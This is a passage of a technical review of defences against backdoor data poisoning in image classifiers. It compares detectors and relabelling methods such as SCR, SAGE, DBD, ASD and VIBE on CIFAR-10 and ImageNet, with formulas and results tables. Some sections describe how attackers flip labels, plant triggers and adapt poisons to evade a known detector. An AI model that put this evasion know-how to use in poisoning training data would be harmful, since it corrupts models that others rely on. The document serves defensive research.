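| Class-average audit | 1,419 (69) | 3,432 (2,082) |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 (8,555) | never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 10,000 (8,630) | 25,001 (23,617) |
| Spectral signatures | 12,500 (11,145) | never reaches 90% |

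A real defender couldn't stop at exactly 90%, because that requires knowing which labels are false. SPECTRE also has to delete images from every class here. When Dey and Islam gave it the target class, it caught 82.8% of the false labels in the dog-to-cat attack and deleted 1,739 clean images, which is close to the audit's result.

In the dog-to-cat attack, an undefended model classified 94.67% of triggered dogs as cats. The rate was 51.30% for a model retrained after SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, and 24.30% for one retrained after the audit deleted 2,728. A model trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, so the poisoning accounted for about 18 percentage points of the 24.30%. In the truck-to-deer attack, retraining after the audit gave 0.20% attack success and 92.23% clean accuracy, almost as high as the 92.57% from training on correct labels.

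The audit is also faster than SPECTRE. It took 1.08 times as long as ordinary training, including the time to pass the dataset through DINOv2, score it and train once. SPECTRE took twice as long as ordinary training because it needs a trained network first.

These results cover one dataset, one type of network and one working trigger. DINOv2 also represents CIFAR-10 images well enough that comparing neighbours using its features alone classifies 96.3% of them correctly. Dey and Islam warn that the audit may not work on medical scans or satellite images, where the encoder's neighbourhoods may be less meaningful.

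### When a better detection score leaves a worse model

Dey and Islam found that a detector with a higher AUROC, the metric researchers usually use to rank detectors, can be worse at removing a backdoor. They compared the audit with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, and deleted the same number of images with each. In the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning had the higher AUROC (0.959 against 0.951), but after retraining, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the audit.

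AUROC covers the whole ranking, most of which is clean images that are easy to recognise. Deletion affects only the most suspicious few per cent. AUPRC gives more weight to that part, and the audit's AUPRC was higher, at 0.727 against 0.353.

Even a higher AUPRC didn't always mean lower attack success. Leaving out the step that drops the 20% furthest from each average lowered AUPRC from 0.727 to 0.673, but also lowered attack success from 25.7% to 23.0%. The audit's results varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, which could explain this 2.7-point drop but not the far larger difference from Confident Learning.

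Dey and Islam also looked for a way to predict, before any attack, whether the audit would work. For each pair of classes, they counted how many images of the first class could be given the second class's label without the neighbour test flagging them. For trucks and deer the count was zero, and the audit removed the backdoor. Three other pairs had counts of 72, 82 and 265, and for each the attack still succeeded about 24% of the time after the audit. The count may separate easy pairs from hard ones, but only one pair with a count of zero went through training.

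### Attackers who know the defence

The audit lost its advantage when the attacker chose labels with the audit in mind. In the dog-to-cat attack, it then caught only 1.4% of the flipped labels, while the cruder neighbour test caught 58.5%.

Switching from the audit to the neighbour test did not clearly help against the attacker who targeted the audit. Attack success was 24.17% after deletion with the audit and 22.20% after deletion with the neighbour test, a difference too small to distinguish from chance over three runs. The neighbour test caught 45.0% of the flips and the audit 28.4%, but deletion with either test reduced attack success by only 4 to 5 points.

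Avoiding detection also weakened the attack. Adding those 4 to 5 points back gives an attack success rate of roughly 28% without a defence, compared with 94.67% for an attacker who ignored the audit. This attacker could choose which labels to change but not their new values, so a more capable attacker might do better.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that, in data poisoning generally, poisoning more samples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to notice. They tested defences that inspect or repair a trained model instead of filtering its data. With trusted images equal to 1% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, they repaired every poisoned model they tested, losing at most 2% accuracy. The trade-off is weaker for attackers who can change the model's parameters directly, and they remain a greater threat.

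### Detectors that use verified examples

Two detectors from 2026, SCR and SAGE, use trusted examples. SCR needs clean images from every class. SAGE needs fewer images in total, but some must be confirmed poisons.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 labelled clean images per class by default. That is 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. SCR takes features from a network trained on the poisoned data and tries to rebuild each image's features h as a weighted average of the clean images with the same label. It keeps what is left over:

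r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ αⱼ = 1

A large remainder can just mean that none of the 30 clean images is similar. SCR therefore looks for a direction that many remainders in one class share, as they might if the same trigger had shifted them all. It selects the classes where this shared shift is unusually strong and flags the images that lie far along it, using the clean images to set the cut-off.

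SCR found an average of 99.71% of poisoned samples across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged an average of 1.96% of clean ones. It found at least 98% of poisoned samples in every test and flagged nothing in unpoisoned datasets. After Yang and colleagues deleted the flagged images and retrained, average attack success was below 1% on all three datasets.

SCR's false alarms are rare overall, but they may remove much of one class. In Yang and colleagues' example, SCR filters only the target class. If that is typical, the 1.96% of clean CIFAR-10 images that it wrongly flags, about 960 images, would be nearly a fifth of that class. On Tiny ImageNet, the average of 0.23% would be almost half of the target class. Some of this damage is visible in the retrained models. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the target class was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when Yang and colleagues deleted exactly the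 poisoned samples.

SCR also assumes that the attacker has a single target class. None of the twelve attacks changed only labels, so it is unknown whether SCR would find FLIP's false labels using features that those labels had distorted.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, need only 22 verified images for CIFAR-10. Twenty are clean, two from each class, and two are confirmed poisons. SAGE compares images using a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and estimates the chance that an image x is poisoned:

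ĝ(x) = Σ gⱼ e^(τ·sim(x, j)) / Σ e^(τ·sim(x, j))

The sums run over the 22 verified images. Here gⱼ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, sim is the similarity of the features, and τ sets how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE deletes x if the result is at least 0.5, which means the two poisons have at least as much total weight as the twenty clean images.

Han and colleagues tested only clean-label attacks. Four of these were backdoors, each poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. SAGE reduced attack success from 91.20% to 13.10% for the Narcissus attack, and from around 90–94% to between 27.20% and 46.20% for the other three. FLARE, a detector that uses all of a network's layers, reduced attack success further on all four, but its clean accuracy was only 46–55%, compared with above 92% for SAGE.

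How evenly the clean images covered the classes mattered more than how many there were. In tests on three attacks without triggers, SAGE wrongly deleted about 180–220 images when the clean images covered all classes equally, and about 1,500–2,200 when Han and colleagues chose them at random.

Confirming even two poisons may be hard. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that altered the image but left its label correct. SAGE also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, and Han and colleagues have not tested their method against this.

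### What a detector has to assume

Suppose a photo agency supplies many of the ship pictures in a dataset and prints a small logo in the corner of each. A network may learn to associate the logo with "ship". A clean-label attacker could produce exactly the same dataset by adding the logo to correctly labelled ships, so no calculation on the images and labels alone could tell the two cases apart.

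A detector therefore needs an assumption about how poisoned data differs from natural data. ABL assumes that a network learns poisoned samples unusually fast, SCR assumes that they share a shift in one class, and SAGE assumes that they resemble known examples. Natural data can also fit these assumptions. When Yang and colleagues removed the step that selects suspicious classes, SCR wrongly flagged 47% to 63% of clean images, because ordinary variation within a class can produce a shared shift.

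Knowledge from outside the dataset can expose a false label, so the DINOv2 audit can work without any verified images. Such knowledge does not help with a patched image of a ship that is correctly labelled "ship".

A defender who already had a model that classifies a patched cat as "cat" could also find the poisoned sample by comparing the model's prediction with the stored label. In Dey and Islam's control experiment, the class-average test separated false labels from correct ones almost perfectly when it used features from a network trained on correct labels. A defender with such a model could also replace the false label with the model's prediction instead of deleting the sample.

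## Relabelling the suspected samples

A defender who relabels suspected samples has to find them and then choose their new labels. The model that supplies these labels is usually trained on the same poisoned dataset, so it may have learned the trigger. Most repair methods therefore try to prevent that model from learning the trigger.

### Returning a cluster to its source class

An early repair gives a whole group of samples the same new label. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) applies this repair to the clusters found by its detector. The detector uses the features of a network trained on the poisoned data to split each class into two clusters. It splits clean classes too, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

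In the test that worked best, the defender leaves a cluster out, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the missing samples. Let l be the number of these samples that the new network assigns to their stored label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is below a threshold (1 by default), the defender treats the cluster as poisoned and the most common other class as the source class, from which the attacker took the images. Chen and colleagues relabel the cluster with the source class and continue training the original network on the relabelled samples.

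They poisoned MNIST by adding a pattern to images of each digit and labelling them as the next digit. Training on the relabelled samples alone converged in 14 epochs, while retraining from scratch on the full dataset took 80. On a mixture of clean and triggered test images, the error for each digit fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%. The starting error suggests that about a third of the test images had the trigger. If so, the repaired network misclassified no more than about 5% of the triggered images of any digit, so it recovered the correct labels as well as stopping the attack.

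The repair saves less time if the defender uses the leave-out test, because that test already trains a new network without the suspected cluster. Looking at the images is quicker. Chen and colleagues suggest making a mosaic of the images in each cluster. In their traffic-sign example, the mosaic clearly shows stop signs with sticky notes, all labelled as speed limits.

Giving a cluster one new label assumes that all its poisoned samples come from one source class. When this is true, the repair can work even if the new network misclassifies many of the images. The network recognised only 45% of the patched stop signs, but it assigned far fewer to their stored label, so the test still marked the cluster as poisoned. As long as "stop sign" was the most common prediction, relabelling the whole cluster would have corrected all of them. In the example of the patched cat, however, the 5,000 images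 can come from nine classes. A single new label would then be wrong for about eight images in nine.

### Relabelling each image with a second model

MeCa, the defence in *Mellivora Capensis*, gives each suspected image its own label. To find the poisoned images, it first makes the backdoor stronger. It then pastes a small patch of adversarial noise at a random place on each training image and measures how much the network's prediction changes. Predictions for poisoned images tend to change less, because the trigger usually still determines them.

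MeCa treats the images whose predictions change most as clean, trains the network to misclassify them, and continues ordinary training on the rest. After several rounds, the network still responds to the trigger but misclassifies many clean images. MeCa then classifies an image as clean if the network's prediction differs from the stored label, and as poisoned if they match.

MeCa trains a second network only on the images judged clean. It uses this network to predict a new label for each remaining image, then fine-tunes the network on both groups. This produces a complete relabelled dataset as well as a model.

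On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, relabelling and fine-tuning raised average clean accuracy across eight attacks from 84.29% to 86.65%. Average attack success fell from 0.33% to 0.03%, but it was already zero for seven of the eight attacks before relabelling. The experiments measure only clean accuracy and attack success, so they don't show how many of the new labels were correct or how many triggered images the model classified correctly.

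D-ST, a defence by Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), also sorts the images before training, but it relies on the opposite sign. As *Mellivora Capensis* describes the approach, transforming an image, for example by rotating it, changes a backdoored network's features more when the image is poisoned than when it is clean. Both observations can be true because rotation moves or distorts the trigger itself, while a small patch of noise may leave it intact.

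### Missed poisons and wrong new labels

Suppose a detector finds 4,500 of the 5,000 patched images, and a second model relabels them with 85% accuracy. The 500 missed images are still labelled "ship", and 675 of the relabelled images have a wrong label. If the model's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 75 of those 675 are also labelled "ship".

The missed images are more dangerous, even though there are fewer of them, because they all link the patch to the same label. The other wrong labels mostly act as noise, which may lower accuracy a little but doesn't teach the network a new response to the patch.

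The correctly relabelled images also counteract the missed ones. Let r be the share of patched images that the detector finds, and e the share of those that the second model labels with the target label. The share of all patched images that still have the target label is

q = (1 − r) + r·e

In this example, q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.017, or about 11.5%. About 11% of the whole dataset now has the label "ship", so the patch gives almost no information about whether an image is a ship.

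Deleting the images that the same detector flags leaves 500 patched images, all labelled "ship". They make up 1.1% of the remaining dataset, and in the experiments with Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), several attacks succeeded almost every time at half that rate. Relabelling can therefore work despite detection errors that would make deletion fail, at least if the network's response to the patch roughly follows these shares.

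This advantage depends on e. If the second model has learned the trigger and labels all 4,500 images "ship", q is 100% and the repair changes nothing. If it labels only half of them "ship", q is 55%.

Wrong labels are also no longer random noise when they are consistent. If the patch led the second model to label most of the images "frog", the network could learn to associate the patch with "frog". Recovery would then be low, even though attack success would also be low.

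### Learning features before using any labels

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li et al., 2022) introduces DBD, which tries to prevent the network from learning the trigger by first training it without labels. It uses SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains the network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image. The alterations, such as cropping, colour changes and blurring, often damage the trigger. The network also has no label to link the patch to. After this training, the features of a patched cat are close to those of other cats.

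DBD then freezes these features and trains a small classifier on them, using all the images and their stored labels. A patched cat labelled "ship" is hard to fit because its features resemble those of other cats, so its loss stays high. In ABL, by contrast, poisoned images have the lowest loss because the network learns its features from the poisoned labels. DBD treats the labels of the lowest-loss half of the dataset as correct. It measures loss with symmetric cross-entropy, which is designed for data with false labels and separates clean and poisoned images better than ordinary cross-entropy.

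Finally, DBD removes the labels from the other half and fine-tunes the whole network with a semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled images together. The loss has the form

L = Σ L_s(x, y) + λ Σ L_u(x)

The first sum is over the images with trusted labels, the second is over the unlabelled images, and λ sets how much the unlabelled images count. *DLP* (2024) also uses semi-supervised learning, to improve a model when the defender has very few trusted labels.

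DBD uses a semi-supervised method called MixMatch. For each unlabelled image, MixMatch averages the network's predictions over several altered copies. It then sharpens the average probabilities pₖ into a pseudolabel:

qₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

DBD sets T to 0.5, which squares each probability before rescaling. If the average is 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% ship, the pseudolabel is about 78% cat, 20% dog and 2% ship. Pseudolabels change as the network learns, and DBD chooses the trusted half again after every epoch, so it can correct early mistakes later.

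On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, DBD reduced attack success to 0.96% for BadNets, 1.73% for Blend and 0.39% for WaNet. Clean accuracy was between 91.20% and 92.41%. That is two to three points lower than without a defence, although Huang and colleagues describe the loss as less than 2%.

### Letting the trusted pool grow

ASD, the defence in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023), starts with ten verified clean images per class instead of learning all the features first. It also uses MixMatch. At first, only the verified images have labels, and the whole training set is treated as unlabelled.

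For the first 60 epochs, ASD expands the trusted pool by ten images per class every five epochs, choosing those with the lowest loss. The pool then becomes the half of the whole dataset with the lowest loss. Because ASD no longer takes a fixed number from each class, it selects fewer poisoned images from the target class.

After 90 epochs, the high-loss images include both poisoned images and clean ones that are hard to classify. ASD separates them by how quickly a network can learn their stored labels. It copies the network, trains the last three layers of the copy for one epoch on the whole poisoned dataset, and measures how far each image's loss falls. The loss falls faster on poisoned images than on hard clean ones because the trigger is easy to learn. ASD therefore adds the images with the smallest fall to the trusted pool, then discards the copy.

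Gao and colleagues compared ASD with DBD and ABL against six attacks on each of three datasets. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success.

| Dataset | No defence | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% / 99.4% | 88.7% / 2.1% | 91.5% / 17.0% | 93.3% / 1.1% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% / 99.9% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 90.8% / 33.4% | 97.0% / 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset | 80.0% / 90.1% | 80.2% / 0.5% | 82.0% / 18.4% | 82.7% / 0.3% |

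ASD also took less time than DBD on CIFAR-10, about 2.8 hours compared with 12.7. ABL took less than an hour, but Gao and colleagues first had to search for settings that suited each attack.

These results do not measure recovery. In Hu and colleagues' tests against ISSBA, ASD recovered far fewer triggered images than DBD. Both methods use pseudolabels, so pseudolabels alone do not ensure recovery. ASD may have recovered fewer images because it gave many of them the same wrong pseudolabels, as in the "frog" example.

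### When the relabelling model has learned the trigger

Huang and colleagues replaced DBD's self-supervised features with features from ordinary supervised training on the poisoned labels and kept the rest of the method. Attack success was between 98.40% and 100% for all four attacks. The backdoor can survive because patched images now have a low loss, so many of them enter the trusted half with the label "ship". The network is also likely to give "ship" as the pseudolabel to any patched images in the other half.

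Even the normal version of DBD can fail like this. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, DBD's high average attack success rate came mainly from four of the 18 tests, where the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. Two of these used Blend, and two used an input-aware attack that generates a different trigger for each image. They blame the step in which DBD trains its classifier on every stored label, including the false ones. If the self-supervised features still contain the trigger, the classifier can link it to the target label, and the pseudolabels will then repeat the error. But the result may depend on details of the attack. Huang and colleagues reported 0.16% attack success for Blend on an ImageNet subset when the picture blended into the images was random noise.

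ASD depends on its verified images in a similar way. Gao and colleagues put poisoned images among the 100 that the defender believes are clean. With one to three poisoned images, attack success never exceeded 4.1%. With four, it was 1.3% for BadNets and 5.4% for WaNet, but 99.9% for Blend and 98.9% for the label-consistent attack. A defender who checks 100 images carefully should usually miss fewer than four poisoned ones, but clean-label poisons are hard to recognise by eye.

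Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, warn that relabelling with a backdoored network can strengthen the backdoor. They train two networks and use one to correct the other. The Victim learns the trigger on purpose. After one epoch on the whole dataset, it trains only on suspicious images, which are those whose predictions have low entropy:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Low entropy means that the network assigns most of the probability to one class. Networks learn poisoned images quickly, so their predictions on these images reach low entropy early in training.

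The Beneficiary, the network the defender intends to use, trains on the remaining images. Some of these may still be poisoned, so Zhu and colleagues blend the part of each image that most affects the network with the same area of another image. This can break up a trigger that the Victim missed.

The Beneficiary then gives each suspicious image a pseudolabel, but the Victim's prediction lowers the score of the target class. Suppose the Beneficiary gives a patched image of a cat a 50% probability of being a ship and 40% of being a cat, while the Victim gives "ship" 99%. One simple correction would multiply each of the Beneficiary's probabilities by one minus the Victim's probability for that class. This leaves 0.5% for "ship" and almost 40% for "cat", so the image gets back its original label, "cat".

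Zhu and colleagues report that the full method prevents backdoors from six attacks on two datasets while preserving clean accuracy. However, their stated aim is to avoid the target label, not to recover the original one.

### What happens to rare images with correct labels

A relabelling model can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues left out one cluster of correctly labelled fives, the new network classified only 57% of them as fives. The cluster probably contained particular ways of writing a five, and leaving it out removed most of the examples from which the network could have learned to recognise them. Relabelling each image with the network's prediction would have made 43% of these labels wrong. The leave-out test prevented this because "five" was still by far the most common prediction, so the cluster kept its label.

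DBD puts many more correct labels at risk. With 5% poisoning, CIFAR-10 has 2,500 poisoned images, but DBD removes the labels from 25,000. Even if these include every poisoned image, the other 22,500 had correct labels. If 10% of the pseudolabels for those 22,500 images were wrong, DBD would create 2,250 false labels, almost as many as the attacker did.

These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. An ordinary photograph of a ship has a low loss and usually keeps its label. The network may confuse a ship photographed from above with an aeroplane, so the photograph loses its label and may get "aeroplane" as its pseudolabel. Further training reinforces the mistake. This may barely affect average accuracy while making the network much worse at recognising ships from above.

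The last stage of ASD is designed to recover hard clean images, and without it clean accuracy was only about 80% on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues also found that ASD's trusted pool contained many more of these images than DBD's, and similarly few poisoned ones. But this stage can work only if the model takes longer to learn hard images than to learn the trigger. Rare images that share an obvious feature, such as a photographer's logo, could still look poisoned.

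### Clean-label poisons

In a clean-label attack, the correct label is also the one the attacker wants. If the relabelling model correctly labels an image of a ship with the patch as "ship", the training data still links the patch to "ship". A wrong label would weaken that link but add a label error to a dataset that had none. The Victim's correction could cause this error, because it would lower the score for "ship" on these images.

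DBD and MeCa still did well against such attacks. DBD reduced the success rate of the label-consistent attack from about 99% to at most 0.34%. MeCa's relabelling step reduced the success rate of SIG, an attack that adds a wave pattern to images of the target class, from 2.64% to 0.22%. SIG was the only one of the eight attacks for which relabelling lowered clean accuracy, from 87.69% to 86.59%, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

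Restoring correct labels can't explain this protection. *Mellivora Capensis* suggests that a network that has already learned the ordinary task is hard to backdoor by further training. The same reasoning may apply to DBD, whose self-supervised features distinguish ships from other objects before it uses any labels. The network then has less need to rely on the patch.

Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, leave the labels alone and repair the images. Their method starts with a reference set that is mostly clean and adds small changes to the other images so that their features are distributed more like those of the reference set. It minimises

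(distance between the two distributions) + weight × (size of the changes)

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, like moving a pile of earth into a new shape. This method keeps the correct label on a clean image that the detector wrongly flagged. However, it can't repair a poisoned-label attack, because removing the patch from a cat image labelled "ship" would leave the wrong label in place.

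### What relabelling adds over deletion

When the poisoning rate is low and the detector is good, relabelling the suspected samples can improve accuracy only slightly over deleting them. In Dey and Islam's truck-to-deer experiment, with 3% of the labels poisoned, deleting the suspected images left clean accuracy only about a third of a percentage point below that of training on correct labels. Perfect relabelling would have gained no more than that.

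MeCa's gain at 5% poisoning was much larger, but recovered poisoned images probably account for only part of it. Across the seven attacks that change labels, relabelling raised average accuracy from 83.8% to 86.7%. Without relabelling, the average for the same attacks was 83.5% at 10% poisoning, 83.9% at 15% and 82.0% at 20%. Poisoning another 7,500 images therefore lowered accuracy by less than two points, while relabelling at the 5% rate, where only 2,500 images were poisoned, raised it by almost three. Much of the gain could have come from the clean images that MeCa had wrongly judged to be poisoned, which relabelling also returned, or from the extra training the network received during fine-tuning.

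Huang and colleagues found that discarding suspected images can lower clean accuracy when the filter is crude. With DBD's features frozen, they trained the classifier on all the images and then fine-tuned it on the trusted half. The fine-tuning lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points, depending on the attack. Under BadNets, clean accuracy fell from 82.34% to 78.94%, while attack success fell from 5.12% to 4.02%. The full method reached 92.41% clean accuracy, but it also retrained the features, so the extra 13 points do not all come from the pseudolabels.

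Relabelling has a larger potential advantage over deletion at high poisoning rates. If an attacker has poisoned half of CIFAR-10, deletion leaves at most 25,000 images, while accurate relabelling could restore all 50,000. But the relabelling model then has fewer clean images to learn from, and a detector with the same detection rate misses more poisoned ones. DBD's filter would also admit a poisoned image to its trusted set for every clean image it left out. Huang and colleagues found that DBD still prevented backdoors at 20% poisoning, but they did not compare it with deletion at that rate.

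A fair comparison of relabelling and deletion would apply each to the same flagged images at several poisoning rates, with equal training time, and measure both recovery and clean accuracy.

The choice also depends on how much the defender trusts the relabelling model. When the detector has found nearly all of a small number of poisoned images, deletion is safer because it cannot create new false labels. When the detector misses many poisoned images or flags many clean ones, a reliable relabelling model can limit both kinds of damage. But every method here first has to select stored labels to treat as correct, and several of the worst failures happened when that selection included poisoned labels.

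## Inferring a clean label for every sample

*Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025) presents VIBE, a method that treats the correct label of every image as unknown and the stored label as possibly false evidence about it. During training, VIBE estimates how likely each class is to be the correct label of each image, and the classifier learns from these estimates. VIBE therefore doesn't have to choose which stored labels to trust before it starts, as other relabelling methods do.

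### The stored label as evidence

Let x be an image, y its stored label and l its hidden correct label. VIBE splits the probability of the stored label into two parts:

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|l,x) · p(l|x), summed over all classes l

The first factor, p(y|l,x), models label corruption. It is the probability that an image x with correct label l carries the stored label y. The defender discards this factor after training. The second factor, p(l|x), is the classifier the defender wants.

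Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each correct label:

p(l|x,y) = p(y|l,x) · p(l|x) / p(y|x)

Suppose a picture of a parrot has the stored label "tiger", and these are the only two classes. The classifier gives "parrot" 90% and "tiger" 10%, and a real tiger would carry the label "tiger" 95% of the time. If a parrot picture like this one carries the label "tiger" 20% of the time, the probability that the correct label is "parrot" is

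0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.65

If the corruption model sets that chance to 2% instead of 20%, the answer falls to about 0.16 and the false label remains, even though the classifier is the same. The table shows two more cases.

| Chance that such a parrot carries the label "tiger" | Inferred chance of "parrot" |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.65 |
| 11% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.16 |

The 11% comes from the example of the patched cat. If the attacker changes the labels of 5,000 of the 45,000 images that do not show ships, about 11% of those images carry the label "ship". A corruption model that uses only the class would learn roughly this figure for all cats, patched or not. A model that also uses the image can learn that patched images nearly always carry the label "ship", whatever they show. The stored label then carries almost no information, as in the 95% row, and the inferred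 label follows the classifier's estimate.

Sabolić and colleagues built both versions, called here class-only and image-aware. They argue that a low poisoning rate makes inference easier, because stored and correct labels agree more often. This is true for the dataset as a whole, but a low rate also makes each false label more believable. At 1% poisoning, a class-only model would estimate the chance of corruption at about 1.1%, and the classifier would have to assign "parrot" a probability of almost 99% to outweigh the label "tiger".

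### A lower bound to maximise

VIBE trains both parts together by making the stored labels as probable as possible, which means maximising ln p(y|x) over the dataset. Because the correct labels are hidden, it works with a lower bound. Let q(l) be any set of probabilities for the correct label of one image. Multiplying and dividing by q(l) changes nothing:

ln p(y|x) = ln Σ q(l) · [p(y|l,x) · p(l|x) / q(l)]

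The sum is now an average weighted by q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

ln p(y|x) ≥ Σ q(l) · ln [p(y|l,x) · p(l|x) / q(l)]

The two sides are equal when q is the answer from Bayes' rule. For the parrot with 20% corruption, the left side is ln 0.275, or −1.29. The right side is also −1.29 when q is 65% parrot and 35% tiger, but it falls to −1.34 when q is an even split.

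This suggests training with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between improving q with the network fixed and improving the network with q fixed.

But a high likelihood does not guarantee correct labels. For a patched cat image labelled "ship", the classifier could predict "cat" and the corruption model could account for the false label. Alternatively, the classifier could learn the patch and predict "ship", with the corruption model treating the label as correct. Both explanations can make the stored label almost certain. If the corruption model depends only on the class, the wrong explanation fits better, because the model ignores the patch and gives any cat only an 11% chance of being labelled "ship". VIBE therefore also uses features learned without labels and limits how many images each class can take, to favour the right explanation.

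### Sharing the images out among the classes

The limit comes from optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from suppliers to customers at the lowest total cost when every supplier has a fixed stock and every customer needs a fixed amount. In VIBE, each of the N images supplies 1/N, and each class l takes a share π_l of the total. The cost of assigning image i to class l is

C_il = −ln [p(yᵢ|l,xᵢ) · p(l|xᵢ)]

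This is high when the class explains the image and its stored label badly. The plan Q, which records how much of each image goes to each class, minimises

Σ Q_il · C_il − (1/λ) · H(Q)

H(Q) is the plan's entropy, which is higher when the plan spreads images over several classes. A larger λ gives the entropy less weight. With λ = 1 and no class shares, the solution is exactly Bayes' rule.

The class shares matter most when the false labels outnumber the real ones. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so an attacker who relabels 5,000 images from other classes leaves 5,500 images with the target label. If every class must take the same share, the plan has room for only 500 images in the target class. It will tend to move the images that fit another class well, such as a picture of a fox that the attacker relabeled.

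VIBE finds the plan with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. It raises each value of p(y|l,x) · p(l|x) to the power λ, then alternately rescales the values for each image to add up to 1/N and the values for each class to add up to π_l, until both conditions hold. Sabolić and colleagues set λ to 25, which makes most pseudolabels nearly certain. In the parrot example, odds of 1.9 to 1 become more than eight million to 1 before the class shares have any effect. A slightly wrong corruption model can therefore produce a very confident false pseudolabel.

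### The training procedure

In the main version, training runs as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images without their labels, using a self-supervised method called All4One.
2. Infer a pseudolabel for each image by optimal transport.
3. Train the network for 1,000 steps with these pseudolabels fixed.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the network has trained for 30,000 steps.

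For each image, the third step minimises

−Σ q(l) · ln p(l|x) − Σ q(l) · ln p(y|l,x)

The first term trains the classifier to match the pseudolabels. The second trains the corruption model to explain how images with those pseudolabels got their stored labels.

Self-supervised pretraining matters because expectation-maximisation can settle on a poor solution if it starts in the wrong place. Pretraining also takes up most of VIBE's running time. On CIFAR-100, it took 8.5 hours and the rest of VIBE took 0.9 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for all of ASD.

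### Attack success in the experiments

Sabolić and colleagues compared VIBE with ABL, DBD, ASD, CBD and the Victim and Beneficiary method. They poisoned 10% of the images in most tests, but 2.5% for the clean-label attack LC and 1% for Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, which are designed to keep poisoned images from standing out in a network's features. The table gives attack success averaged over the individual attacks. It omits CBD, which averaged over 70% on all three datasets.

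| Defence | CIFAR-10 (8 attacks) | CIFAR-100 (4 attacks) | 30 ImageNet classes (4 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| ABL | 12.2% | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| DBD | 13.5% | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| ASD | 37.8% | 15.5% | 4.7% |
| Victim and Beneficiary | 17.6% | 20.6% | 0.2% |
| VIBE, class-only | 6.8% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| VIBE, image-aware | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The paper claims a lead of more than 12 percentage points over the best older defence on CIFAR-10, but the actual lead is 9 points. Its printed averages for several older defences are higher than its individual results imply.

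Most of this lead comes from Adap-Blend, which succeeded 81.9% of the time against ABL, 99.9% against DBD and 9.0% against image-aware VIBE. Over the other seven attacks, DBD averaged 1.2%, ABL 2.2% and VIBE 2.4%. VIBE's main advantage on CIFAR-10 is that it never failed badly, while every older defence let at least one attack succeed more than 80% of the time. It also kept clean accuracy at 94.3%, almost the same as without a defence.

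The image-aware version did better than the class-only one against Adap-Blend, lowering attack success from 36.7% to 9.0%, but worse against Adap-Patch, raising it from 1.1% to 8.6%. VIBE stayed effective when Sabolić and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of BadNets between 0.1% and 20%. Changing seven of VIBE's settings had little effect on attack success, but they tested this only against BadNets on CIFAR-10, which all the defences they compared could stop.

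One test of VIBE used the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million images, and a frozen public encoder, DINOv2, in place of VIBE's own pretraining. Across five attacks, class-only VIBE averaged 83.0% clean accuracy and 0.0% attack success, compared with 81.6% and 1.0% for DBD. Logistic regression on the same features, with no defence, reached 78.8% and 3.7%, so the frozen features already provided most of the protection. They did not on CIFAR-100, where logistic regression on DINOv2 features still gave 57.7% attack success and VIBE reduced it to 0.0%.

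### Evidence that the labels are right

Sabolić and colleagues do not report a recovery rate. They write that lower attack success indicates more accurate recognition of poisoned samples, but a model that doesn't predict the target label can still predict another wrong one.

The VIBE paper reports that its pseudolabels match 99% of the correct labels on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. These figures cover the whole training set, and the paper does not give the poisoning rate used for them. On CIFAR-10, 99% accuracy leaves about 500 wrong pseudolabels. At the usual poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 images would be poisoned, so even if all the errors were among them, VIBE would have corrected about 90% of the false labels. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about half.

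In a separate test as a detector, VIBE flagged 99% of the poisoned images under BadNets, 96% under Blend and 98% under WaNet, and wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean ones. The description suggests that VIBE flags an image when its pseudolabel differs from its stored label. If so, it gave nearly all the poisoned images pseudolabels other than the target label, but the test does not show whether those pseudolabels were correct.

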